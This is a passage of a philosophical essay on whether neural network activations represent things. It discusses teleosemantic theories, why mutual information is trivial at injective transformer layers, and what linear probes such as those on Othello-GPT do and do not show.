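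A model trained on a task about text can also have internal states whose contents are not about text. Williams points out that a model could work out the real capital as a step towards predicting what a speaker with poor geography would say. The model might instead rely only on which city names tend to appear with which countries. These explanations make different predictions for countries whose best-known city is not the capital, such as Australia, where it is Sydney, and interventions on activations could help to decide between them. Williams stresses that such an experiment has to measure success in a way that matches the model's training. For a model that has only learned to predict text, the measure should be the probability of the answer rather than its truth. Othello-GPT learned only to predict moves, but which moves are legal depends on the position on the board. On Shea's theory,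 information about the position is therefore a good candidate for the content of its activations, whereas Dretske's rule selected the list of moves.

Later training can change a state's function, much as penguins' flippers lost the function of flight. Some theories of biological function therefore count only recent selection. But engineers often freeze part of a network and train the rest, so there is no selection among alternatives in the frozen part. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Schwartz's suggestion that a trait keeps its function through a period without variation if it remains useful. Suppose the kennel's engineers take the wildlife camera's network, freeze the dog-and-fox unit, and train a new final layer to find dogs. The unit is still useful, but for a different task. On a producer-based theory, its content would probably still be "dog or fox". On Shea's theory, it could become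 "dog", depending on how the new layer uses the unit.

Harding adds that language models also learn from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights, and that it is unclear whether this learning counts as stabilisation. If it does, an activation's content could change during a conversation.

### Networks without a history

Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and creates a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a man. The duplicate, Swampman, behaves like the original but has no history of selection or learning, so historical theories imply that his internal states have no content. *Making AI Intelligible*, which adapts ideas from teleosemantics to AI, acknowledges that this is arguably a bad result.

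Shea accepts that a newly created creature with no history has no states that can be right or wrong. He compares two newly created swamp monkeys, one that reaches for the grapes it sees and one that always reaches 15 degrees to their right. At first nothing makes either monkey's reaching a success or a failure. Once reaching has fed the first monkey and not the second, the first begins to have states that can be right or wrong. Landau and Keren take this to show that the lack of an evolutionary history need not stop language models from representing things.

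The neural network equivalent of Swampman would be a file of randomly generated numbers that happens to match a trained network's weights exactly. For a billion 16-bit weights, the odds of such a match are one in 2 to the power of 16 billion. The two networks would give the same answer to every photograph, but if both labelled a fox as a dog, on a historical theory only the trained one would be misrepresenting the fox. A network made by copying the trained weights to another computer is a different case. It has those weights because training favoured them in the original, so it can inherit their functions.

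Shea's reply helps this network less than it helps Swampman. Deployed networks often run with fixed weights, so they don't learn from their mistakes, and survival creates functions only for organisms. An engineer might find that the duplicate works and keep it, but its function would then depend on the engineer's intentions. Training the duplicate might not help either. If the original had reached a point where the gradient was zero, the same training data would leave the duplicate's weights unchanged. Feedback would have corrected any departure from those weights, but there was none, so it is doubtful that the training contributed to the network's dispositions.

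Heemskerk avoids the problem by using functions that don't depend on history. On this approach, which comes from Robert Cummins, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system. The trained network and its random duplicate then have the same functions, and Heemskerk argues that such functions still allow misrepresentation. But someone has to specify the capacity. The dog-and-fox unit contributes to finding both dogs and members of the dog family, and it is harder to say which the network is supposed to find without appealing to its history.

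### The charge of presupposition

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that teleosemantics cannot explain how a system first comes to represent anything. Wu accepts that natural selection doesn't presuppose representation, and does not dispute the theory's account of content in systems that already represent. But the theory requires something later in the system to use the state. If this means using it as a guide to the world, the system is already representing. Explaining that use by earlier selection requires an earlier use, which leads to a regress. Wu makes the same objection to Shea's theory, which requires a suitable architecture around the state.

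Defenders can reply that the network's use of the unit need not be representational at first. Before training, the kennel's unit has random incoming weights and a random weight v to the "dog" score. If v is slightly positive, training on the dogs makes the unit respond more to muzzles. As the unit becomes more active for dogs than for other things, training increases v, and a larger v makes training change the incoming weights more. The unit's correlation with dogs and the network's reliance on that correlation develop together, as Shea's theory allows, and defenders can describe this process without assuming that the unit already represents dogs.

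Wu would answer that a physical description doesn't explain why the resulting states count as representations. But on a teleosemantic theory, representing consists in having a function of this kind, so nothing further needs explaining. Wu also rejects the reply that every explanation has to stop somewhere, comparing it to using genetic replication to explain the first replicator. That comparison fits a theory that starts with states already used as guides to the world, but not one that starts with random weights and a loss function.

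Wu's definition of the target creates a further difficulty, because it requires errors to count as failures within the system's own organisation, not merely in an observer's judgement. A deployed network with fixed weights may have nothing that registers its mistake about a fox. The loss registered such mistakes during training, but a separate program computed it from labels that people supplied. Defenders can treat that program as part of the system or reject the requirement. Rejecting it seems more reasonable, because a toad can mistake a scrap of card for food without having any way to notice.

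## Why mutual information is too cheap in a deterministic network

Most of the theories described so far require a state to carry information about what it represents, and some add a further condition, such as a function. In a neural network, the information requirement excludes very little.

1. A state represents every property it carries information about.
2. The input to a network carries some information about almost every property.
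3. A layer that produces a different activation for every input carries all the information in the input.
4. Almost every layer of a language model does produce a different activation for every input.
5. So almost every layer of a language model represents almost every property.

The first premise is roughly Baker and colleagues' Level 1. The rest of the argument combines two easily confused facts, that properties in the world are correlated with one another and that layers preserve the information they receive.

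Correlation alone can make a network unit, a brain cell or a thermometer carry information about things it does not respond to. Suppose that grass appears in 75 per cent of the 400 dog pictures in the earlier set of 1,000 images and in 40 per cent of the others, and that the dog-and-fox unit does not respond to grass. Its activity still carries about 0.06 bits about grass, because a dog is more likely when the unit is active, and grass is more likely when there is a dog. Dog ownership also varies from country to country, so the unit probably carries a little information about where the photographer lives.

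But the amounts are usually small, and a researcher can remove them by changing the images. The 0.06 bits disappear in a set where grass is equally common with and without dogs. Preservation is harder to avoid, because it gives a layer the most information possible about every property, whichever images the researcher chooses.

### Layers that preserve their input

Let S be the prompt given to a language model, r = f(S) the activation at some layer, and Y any property, such as whether the prompt is a question. Suppose that f is injective, so that different prompts always produce different activations. Someone who knew r could then in principle work out S, which means that

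H(S | r) = 0

Knowing r therefore leaves exactly as much uncertainty about Y as knowing S does, so H(Y | r) = H(Y | S). Subtracting each side from H(Y) gives

I(Y; r) = I(Y; S)

The derivation doesn't rely on particular weights or on how the network acquired them, so it holds for every property at every injective layer, before and after training.

The data-processing inequality leads to the same result. It states that processing can't add information, so I(Y; S) ≥ I(Y; r), where r = f(S). If f is injective, S can also be recovered from r, so I(Y; r) ≥ I(Y; S), and the two quantities must be equal.

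If a layer in a network with random weights produces a different activation for each of the 1,000 images, its activation identifies the image. Within that set, the layer therefore carries the full 0.971 bits about "dog", while the trained dog-and-fox unit's on-or-off activity carries 0.57 bits. Dretske's requirement of certainty doesn't rule out the random layer, since its activation makes it certain which image the network received.

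*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) concludes that BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about parts of speech, or anything else, as the original sentence. This conclusion rests on the assumption that BERT never produces the same vector for two different sentences, or for two positions in one sentence. The paper defends the assumption by arguing that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so even vectors drawn at random would never coincide. If probing means measuring mutual information, looking for syntax in BERT is pointless, because the answer is known in advance.

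### The injectivity theorem

Pimentel and colleagues assumed uniqueness. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved it for decoder-only transformers, the type behind most current chatbots, in which the activation at each position depends only on the text up to that point. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- The vocabulary is finite and prompts have a maximum length.
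- Every component is analytic, meaning roughly that a power series describes it near any point. The activation functions tanh and GELU qualify. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a corner and does not.
- The starting weights come from a continuous random distribution.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Under these assumptions, with probability one, any two different prompts produce different activations at the last token.

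The proof takes two prompts, s and s′, and considers the squared distance between their activations as a function of the weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Because h is analytic, it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by showing how to construct weights that separate the prompts. For example, if the prompts first differ at an early word, one can set the weights so that the last position reads almost entirely from that word. Random starting weights therefore have no chance of landing on a collision. Training doesn't create collisions either, because a gradient-descent step can't flatten a region of weight space that has volume onto a set that has none. Someone could still build a collision on purpose, for instance by giving two words the same initial vector.

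*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to each layer separately. The argument probably applies to single units too, because the difference between a unit's values for two prompts is also an analytic function of the weights. The dog-and-fox unit had only 0.57 bits in the earlier table because the table recorded only whether the unit was active, not its exact value.

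Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions by running 100,000 prompts through six language models. They compared about 5 billion pairs of last-token activations and found none that coincided. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last, while a collision was defined by a threshold of 0.000001. For two smaller models, they then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, extended each with every token in the vocabulary in turn, and compared over 343 billion pairs, again finding no collisions. These tests cover a minute share of the possible prompts, so the case for injectivity rests mainly on the theorem.

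They also turned the result into an algorithm, SIPIT, which recovers a prompt from one layer's activations. It feeds candidate first tokens to the model until one reproduces the recorded activation at the first position, keeps that token, and moves on to the second position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. SIPIT needs the activations at all positions. The theorem implies that the last activation alone determines the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues left efficient recovery from that activation to future work.

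### Rounding and recovery

The proofs are for exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so some prompts must share an activation once prompts are long enough. The last activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 components, or 65,536 bits if each component takes 16. Each token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits to specify, so the possible prompts start to outnumber the possible activations at around 3,900 tokens. However, most of those prompts are gibberish that nobody will ever type.

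Rounding has little effect on real text. Von Strauss tested models from the Llama-3 and Qwen families on 100,000 texts and found no collisions with 16-bit numbers or after rounding the activations to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. If that many separate pairs collided among 100,000 equally likely prompts, the activation would leave an average of 0.03 bits of uncertainty about the prompt, out of an original 16.6. Rounding weakens the theorem more than the conclusion because, as von Strauss points out, the guarantee that training preserves injectivity applies only to idealised weights with unlimited precision.

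In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that language models retain little of their input. Badger trained small models to predict the next token, froze them, and trained a decoder to reconstruct 512-token inputs from the last activation alone. For a transformer, the decoder got 5.0 per cent of the tokens right, compared with 4.7 per cent for an untrained model. It got 33.5 per cent right when the frozen transformer had instead been trained as an autoencoder, to reproduce its input.

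The two findings are compatible. Badger also says that practically every model gives different outputs for the different inputs in a finite dataset, but calls a model invertible only if someone can find the inverse within about 96 hours of computing on a V100 graphics processor. The last activation of an ordinary language model contains all the information about the input in Shannon's sense, but little that can be recovered within that limit.

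Recovery of the input text depends on the method even when the activations at all positions are available. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) gradually adjusted an artificial input vector until it reproduced each recorded activation in GPT-2, and only then looked for the nearest real token. They recovered 66.9 per cent of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5 per cent with a longer and wider search. In a comparison on 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them and was at least 27 times faster. Mutual information can't reflect any of these differences, because it places no limit on the reader's computation.

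### The information-bottleneck dispute

A prompt is one of finitely many strings, so it contains a finite amount of information. When inputs vary continuously, as with an idealised sound or image, a layer can preserve an infinite amount of information about them. This became clear during a dispute about why deep learning works.

In 1999, Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck, a way to summarise a variable X when only its information about another variable Y matters. The method is to find the summary T that minimises I(X; T) while keeping I(Y; T) above a chosen level. Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky suggested in 2015 that the layers of a deep network produce summaries of this kind, and in 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby published what looked like strong evidence for this.

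*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) describes an experiment in which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained a small network on an artificial classification task with 12-dimensional inputs. Its units used tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. To measure information, they divided each unit's range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin its value fell into. Early in training, the layers gained information about both the input and the label. In the much longer phase that followed, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded that the network was discarding irrelevant detail, and that this compression explained why deep networks do well on new data.

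In a critical reply from 2018, *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reported that compression depended mainly on the activation function. Networks with tanh showed compression, but networks with ReLU performed about as well without it. Saxe and colleagues also reproduced compression when training on the whole dataset at every step, although Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had attributed it to the randomness of training on small batches.

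*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explained that the quantity both sides had been plotting, the mutual information I(X; T), has the same true value for almost all weights in a deterministic network with tanh units. If the network receives one of 4,096 equally likely inputs, as in the 2017 experiment, the value is log₂ 4,096, or 12 bits, at every layer throughout training. If the input is continuous, the value is infinite, because an activation that preserves a real number preserves all its digits, and each halving of the bin width adds roughly one more bit per dimension, without limit. When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the measurement with smaller and smaller bins, the curves rose towards 12 bits and flattened out.

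The binned measure can fall during training even when a unit's values remain distinct. Suppose two inputs give a tanh unit totals of 0.5 and 0.75. The unit's values are 0.46 and 0.64, which fall into different bins. If training multiplies the weights by four, the totals become 2 and 3 and the values become 0.96 and 0.995. These values still differ, but they share the top bin, so the binned measure no longer distinguishes the two inputs. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that binning measures how tightly a layer clusters its inputs. *To Compress or Not to Compress*, a 2023 review by Shwartz-Ziv and Yann LeCun, accepts this interpretation.

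Goldfeld and colleagues proposed adding a little random noise to every unit during both training and measurement. The noise blurs fine differences, so the mutual information becomes finite and depends on the weights. On a standard handwritten-digit recognition task, a small amount of noise left errors at about 50, while ten times as much raised them to about 2,200. Some networks with noise did compress their inputs during training, by drawing inputs of the same class together.

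In many classification tasks, the input completely determines the label. Kolchinsky and Tracey (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, showed that the layers of an accurate classifier then cannot show the strict trade-off between prediction and compression that the theory had proposed. By the data-processing inequality, if the last layer has nearly all the information about the label, every earlier layer must have at least as much, so no layer has given up much prediction in return for compression.

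The binned and noisy measures estimate how well a reader who can't see fine differences could tell the inputs apart, which may be close to what people want to know about a representation. But the researcher chooses the bin width or the amount of noise, and that choice determines how much information the layer carries. Choosing either one means making an assumption about the reader, which the measure was supposed to avoid.

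### Counting only what the sensors lack

If preserving the input is too cheap, one could refuse to count it. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, take this approach. A camera's internal states correlate closely with the scene in front of it, but Marstaller and colleagues deny that they represent the scene, because the camera only stores what its sensor receives. They define the amount of representation as the information that internal states M share with the environment E beyond what the sensors S already supply:

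R = I(E; M | S)

Marstaller and colleagues tested their measure, R, on simulated agents that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Each agent had four upward-facing sensors with a gap in the middle, and only three of the eight possible sensor patterns identified the block, so to do well an agent had to combine what it sensed at different moments. R rose as the agents evolved and got better at the task. Their definition also allows a representation to be wrong. An agent's memory that a block is moving left can be false, although they hold that the information in its sensors always correlates truthfully with the world.

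The measure R is zero for every property when a network receives its whole input at once. If M is a deterministic function of S, anyone who knows S already knows M, so H(M | S) = 0. I(E; M | S) can't exceed H(M | S), so R is also zero. Even an image classifier that never makes a mistake about dogs would score zero, the same as the camera. What the network learned in training doesn't raise the score, because the weights are the same for every input and a constant carries no mutual information.

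One could instead treat only the current word as the sensor reading and everything earlier as memory. The word "love" alone could be a noun or a verb, but after "greed can blind" it is a noun. A language model's activation at that position can carry its part of speech, so R is no longer zero. However, every layer that preserves the earlier words gets the same score, including a layer with random weights. R is therefore zero if the whole input counts as the sensor reading, and if only the current word does, R has the same problem as plain mutual information.

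### Accepting the result or adding a restriction

Pimentel and colleagues accept the equality. They infer that researchers who want to measure mutual information should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex, and that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT. Their own measurements show that real probes are far from perfect. Probes reading BERT's vectors left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about Turkish parts of speech, while probes reading control word vectors that ignore context left 0.23, although in theory BERT's vectors contain at least as much information. They conclude that the field needs a definition of how easily information can be extracted.

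Nikolaou and colleagues regard injectivity as a sound foundation for probing. They argue that if a probe fails, the information can't be missing. That is right, but if the information is never missing, a successful probe doesn't show that training put it there.

Accepting this result creates problems for theories of content. At an injective layer, Dretske's rule selects the entire prompt as an activation's content, just as it selected the list of moves for Othello-GPT. An activation with that content could never misrepresent the prompt that produced it. Heemskerk's maxMI theory ranks candidate contents in the same order at every injective layer of every network that receives the same inputs, because I(E; r) = I(E; S) for every candidate E.

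Restricting which properties count as contents doesn't change this. Counting only natural kinds, or only properties relevant to the network's task, would exclude the photographer's country. But "dog" would surely still count, and a layer with random weights would still carry all the available information about dogs.

Restricting the reader works better. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, attribute the problem to mutual information's assumption that the reader already knows the true probabilities. They replace this ideal reader with one who starts from limited beliefs and learns from limited data. The information in a state is then how much it improves that reader's predictions. Processing can add information on this measure, so BERT's vectors can contain more information than the sentence.

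The amount of usable information can also be negative. Suppose a reader expects two coins to match and, after seeing one land heads, gives the other a two-thirds chance of heads. If the coins are in fact independent and fair, the reader's average loss rises from 1 bit to about 1.085, so seeing the first coin provides about −0.085 bits. This negative value reflects the reader's error averaged over many tosses, and doesn't make any particular state false. With unlimited data and a rich enough set of beliefs, the measure equals ordinary mutual information. The result therefore depends on how the reader's data and beliefs are limited, and proposals for usable information try to specify which limits are appropriate.

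The remaining option is to restrict the role, as teleosemantic theories do. That excludes layers with random weights, but it is less clear what it excludes in a trained network. The first layer of the kennel's network carries at least as much information about dogs as the last, and the network couldn't find dogs without it. Someone who thinks only the later layers represent dogs has to show that the network uses the two layers' activations differently. For example, the second layer may respond only to edges and patches of colour in the first, while the output may depend on a single direction in the last. Measuring the information in each layer would not reveal that difference.

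## What linear decodability shows

A property is linearly decodable from a layer if a weighted sum of the components of the layer's activation predicts it on new inputs. A linear probe for dogs would probably do badly on the first layer of the kennel's network and well on the last, because the layers hold the information in different formats. Many researchers take linear decodability as a sign that a layer represents a property rather than just preserving information about it.

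### Reading in one step

The case for linear probes is that each unit in the next layer begins by computing a weighted sum of the activation's components, just as a probe does. If a probe can tell dogs from other things with certain weights, a single unit in the next layer could do so with the same weights. If no weighted sum reveals a property, the network needs at least one more layer of processing to extract it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, suggest that networks may store so many features linearly because matrix multiplication lets each unit pick out the ones it needs.

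The vision scientist David Marr remarked that the way information is represented affects how easy it is to do different things with it. Poldrack (2020) illustrates this in *The physics of representation* with a photograph stored as a grid of grey levels. The grid makes it easy to compute the average brightness, which is a weighted sum of the pixels, but hard to tell whether the photograph contains a cat.

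Neuroscientists also treat vision as a problem of format, as Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) note in *Decoding the Brain*. DiCarlo and Cox use "untangling" for the process that makes the information in the retina's signals easy to read. In the space of retinal activity, all the possible views of a dog form a curved surface that is folded up with the surface for foxes. Successive stages of vision flatten and separate the surfaces until a flat boundary can divide them. Researchers can measure this progress by the accuracy of a linear probe but not by mutual information.

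David Kirsh gave a philosophical account of the same idea in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990). He holds that information is explicit when a system can access it immediately, and his test is whether access takes constant time. Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* (2005) contrasts procedural accounts like this one with the classical view of Fodor and Pylyshyn, on which explicit information needs a distinct physical symbol with its own syntactic form. A direction spread across hundreds of units can meet Kirsh's criterion, though it is not obviously the kind of symbol the classical view requires.

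Constant-time extraction is too weak a test of whether a property is represented explicitly. Reading a weighted sum from 4,096 components always takes 4,096 multiplications, but an entire image classifier also performs a fixed number of operations for every photograph, so by this test the pixels of a dog photograph would explicitly represent the dog. The case for linear probes needs the stricter requirement that the very next step of computation could extract the property.

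Goldstein and Levinstein accept successful probing as evidence that language models carry information about the world, and they do not require the probe to be linear. But they caution that, with Othello-GPT, a powerful enough probe could recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules during its own training, and compute the board by itself. Requiring the probe to be linear is meant to prevent this, since a single weighted sum cannot simulate a game move by move.

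### What a linear probe can fit

Linear probes are less restricted than they sound, because activations have so many dimensions. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 how many ways of sorting a set of points into two classes a flat boundary can achieve. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Take p points in N dimensions, in general position, which excludes coincidences such as three points on a line through the origin. There are 2ᵖ ways to label them. The number that a flat boundary through the origin can produce is

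C(p, N) = 2 × [ (p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1) ]

The proof adds one point at a time. Consider a labelling of the first p points that some boundary produces. If such a boundary can also pass through the new point, a slight tilt puts that point in either class, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to one. Forcing a boundary through a particular point uses up one dimension, so there are C(p, N−1) labellings that double. Hence

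C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1)

and repeated use of this rule gives the formula.

A probe also adds a constant, so its boundary need not pass through the origin. This has the same effect as one extra dimension, so N is 3 for a layer with two units. A linear probe can produce all 8 labellings of three points, but only 14 of the 16 labellings of four. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings it cannot produce put one diagonal pair in one class and the other pair in the other class.

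In a layer with 4,096 units, as in Llama-3.1-8B, N is 4,097. A linear probe can fit every labelling of up to 4,097 inputs. It can fit 98.5 per cent of the labellings of 8,000 inputs, exactly half of those of 8,194, and 1.2 per cent of those of 8,400. So if a researcher tossed a coin to label each of the 1,000 images in the dog-and-fox example, a linear probe on such a layer could reproduce the labels perfectly. The theorem does not depend on training, so this would also be true of a layer with random weights whose activations were in general position.

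### Accuracy on new inputs

Testing probes on new inputs guards against this. With coin-toss labels, a probe would get about half the new images right, however well it fitted the old ones. High accuracy on new images therefore shows that some regularity connects the activations with the property. (Even this safeguard has a gap in language, where a probe can memorise an arbitrary label for each word and repeat it when the word turns up in a new sentence.)

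A property may be linearly decodable from a network's activations only because it was already linearly decodable from the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, count a linearly decodable property as learned only if it could not be decoded linearly from the input data. This condition excludes even rough linear models of gender and of which capital belongs to which country, because a table of how often words occur near each other already contains them.

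Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked several well-known probing results by training classifiers on simple descriptions of the input, such as short sequences of letters and words. On statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, such a classifier separated true from false with 97 to 99 per cent accuracy. Truth probes trained and tested on those statements therefore show little about the model, even though the test statements were new. When both were trained on the number statements and tested on Spanish–English translations, the probes scored 97 per cent and the text classifier scored 49, which is chance. New inputs of the same kind contain whatever shortcuts the training inputs did, so a change of subject matter is a much harder test.

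### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists were arguing about the same inference before it became common in work on language models. Ritchie and colleagues call it the decoder's dictum, which holds that if information can be decoded from neural activity, that is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They reconstruct the reasoning as follows. A brain that stores information in a code must be able to read the code. Its neurons probably do this by taking weighted sums of other neurons' activity. A linear classifier also takes weighted sums, so it can serve as a model of how the brain reads the code, and whatever it decodes is available to the brain.

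Ritchie and colleagues grant, at least for the sake of argument, that a state's content depends on the information it carries. They object to using a classifier as a stand-in for the brain. A linear classifier will use any difference between two sets of recordings, whether or not the brain uses it, and researchers rarely know which difference the classifier has found.

Cells in V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual signals, are arranged in columns, each responding most strongly to lines at a particular angle. These columns are about 2 millimetres wide in humans, and brain scanners can't resolve them because they average activity over blocks of tissue more than 2 millimetres across. Classifiers can nevertheless identify from a scan which way a pattern of lines was tilted. Perhaps the blocks sample the columns unevenly, so that each block responds slightly more to some angles than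 to others. But the classifier might instead be using a bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or responses to the edges of the pattern. Scientists know from other evidence that V1 represents orientation, but the classifier's success may have a different cause.

For motion, the dictum favours the wrong brain region. In one study, classifiers identified motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 but only 65 per cent from MT. Yet most cells in MT respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1, and interfering with MT changes monkeys' judgements of motion. Later work traced the discrepancy to a response bias found in early visual areas but not in MT.

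In response to the objection that no careful scientist believes the dictum, Ritchie and colleagues list influential papers that state or assume it. The motion study rules out restricting the dictum to the regions where decoding works best. This restriction would also make poor decoding evidence against representation. But in part of the macaque brain, researchers could not decode the identity of faces from scans, even though recordings from individual cells there show that identity is strongly represented.

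A more promising reply is to require a link with behaviour. Williams and colleagues (2007) could decode the category of a shape from two areas of the visual system while people tried to identify it. The lateral occipital cortex was the only one of the two where decoding succeeded when the person answered correctly and failed when the answer was wrong. Ritchie and colleagues consider this evidence useful but insufficient, because badly formatted information in one region can correlate with the information elsewhere that guides the answer. They prefer to test a model of how people use the neural activity. For example, if people decide by something like a linear boundary, they should respond more slowly to objects that evoke activity close to it, and two studies found that they do.

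Some of this criticism concerns scanners and does not apply to artificial networks. A probe receives exactly the same numbers as the next layer, and the next layer certainly starts by computing weighted sums of them. But that layer's weights are fixed, while the probe's are fitted to decode the property. Successful linear decoding therefore shows that a next layer with suitable weights could extract the property in one step, but not that the existing layer does.

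### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is the best-known case in which the result of linear probing changed. In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. Its top-ranked next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. A version whose training games used only three of the four possible opening moves did almost as well, so the network had not simply memorised games.

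The probes that classified squares with an error rate of 1.7 per cent had a non-linear layer. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4 per cent of squares at every layer. When the network had random weights, the best error rates were 26.7 per cent for linear probes and 25.4 per cent for non-linear ones. About 53 per cent of the squares were empty, and whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves played. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would therefore be wrong about 23.5 per cent of the time, so the linear probes had learned little about colour. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was non-linear in an essential way.

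Nanda and colleagues labeled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. The accuracies below all come from the same late layer.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 74.8% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, and white otherwise. If one axis stands for mine or yours and the other for whose turn it is, the two black cases are at diagonally opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the two white cases. A probe that takes a weighted sum of the two facts therefore cannot recover the colour, although a non-linear probe can.

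The 2022 measurements were sound, but they supported a conclusion only about the labels "black" and "white". Whether a property is linearly decodable depends on how the researcher describes it and on which inputs they test. If a researcher tested only positions with black to move, "black" and "mine" would be the same label, and a linear probe would recover the colours almost perfectly from the same network.

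Nanda and colleagues describe a hypothetical network that computes gravitational attraction and contains a unit whose value is the square of the distance between two bodies. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. Newton's law uses the square, so the second description may be more natural for the network, even if people usually think in terms of distance.

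Both groups also tested whether the network used the information that the probes decoded. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the non-linear probe's output for a chosen square changed to a different disc, then ran the rest of the network. They compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missing and illegal moves as errors. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 for boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activation at each layer, which reduced the average from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

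These edits produce something close to a textbook case of misrepresentation. The disc on a square is white, the altered activation has the content that it is black, and the network then outputs moves that would be legal only if the disc were black. The false content explains the illegal moves, but the evidence for this explanation comes from the edits. The linear probe could have reached the same 99.6 per cent accuracy even if the network had never used the information about the board.

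Even in this network, the board representation only partly explains the moves. From about the middle of a game, the network often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the probes can recover the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it has simpler methods for crowded boards. Editing the board representation still changes the network's moves late in the game, so it may use several methods at once.

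Later work has confirmed the linear result and made it look less remarkable in one respect. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes for "mine" and "yours" succeed even on a single-layer version of the network. Garg compared the probes with a classifier that knew who had placed each disc but ignored all later changes of colour. For black and white, the classifier scored 80 per cent and a linear probe 74, so the probe's score gave no evidence that the network tracked these changes. For "mine" and "yours", the classifier scored 81 per cent and the probe 99, a gap that needs explaining.

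The separate directions may also be parts of a larger pattern. Decoding the board takes three directions for each of 64 squares, and training the probes separately treats all 192 as unrelated. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats the square and the state of its disc as distinct concepts, and finds structure that the directions share. Successful linear probes may therefore not show how a network builds a content such as "my disc on E6" from its parts.

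### Neither necessary nor sufficient

A property can be linearly decodable without being represented in the demanding sense. For example, the average brightness of a photograph is linearly decodable from the pixels before any network has processed them. In the kennel's network, a linear probe might detect grass in the last layer even if the output weights exactly cancelled that direction. Changes along that direction would then have no effect on the network's output, so an error about grass there could not explain why the network misidentified a dog.

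Linear decodability is also not necessary for representation. A network with several layers left can use a property that the next layer cannot extract in one step. Suppose the value of one unit is very high or very low for dogs and close to zero for everything else. No threshold on that unit separates dogs from the rest, but two units in the next layer, one responding to high values and one to low, could do it together. Anyone who treated linear decodability as necessary in 2022 would have concluded from the colours in Othello-GPT that the network did not represent the board, which the edits showed to be false.

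Some features in language models do not fit on a single line, but whether a linear probe fails on them depends on the property it is trained to detect. Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it to compute, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. No single direction gives a day's position on the circle. A linear probe can still detect "Monday", because a straight line can separate any one day from the other six. It could not use the circle to detect "Monday, Wednesday or Friday", because other days lie between them.

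A weaker requirement would be that a state's content is linearly decodable under some description. Othello-GPT would meet it, but without limits on the descriptions, the requirement would exclude nothing, since any weighted sum of activations perfectly decodes whether the input makes that sum positive. "Mine" is a better description because it has a meaning in the game apart from the network and the rules about legal moves depend on it.

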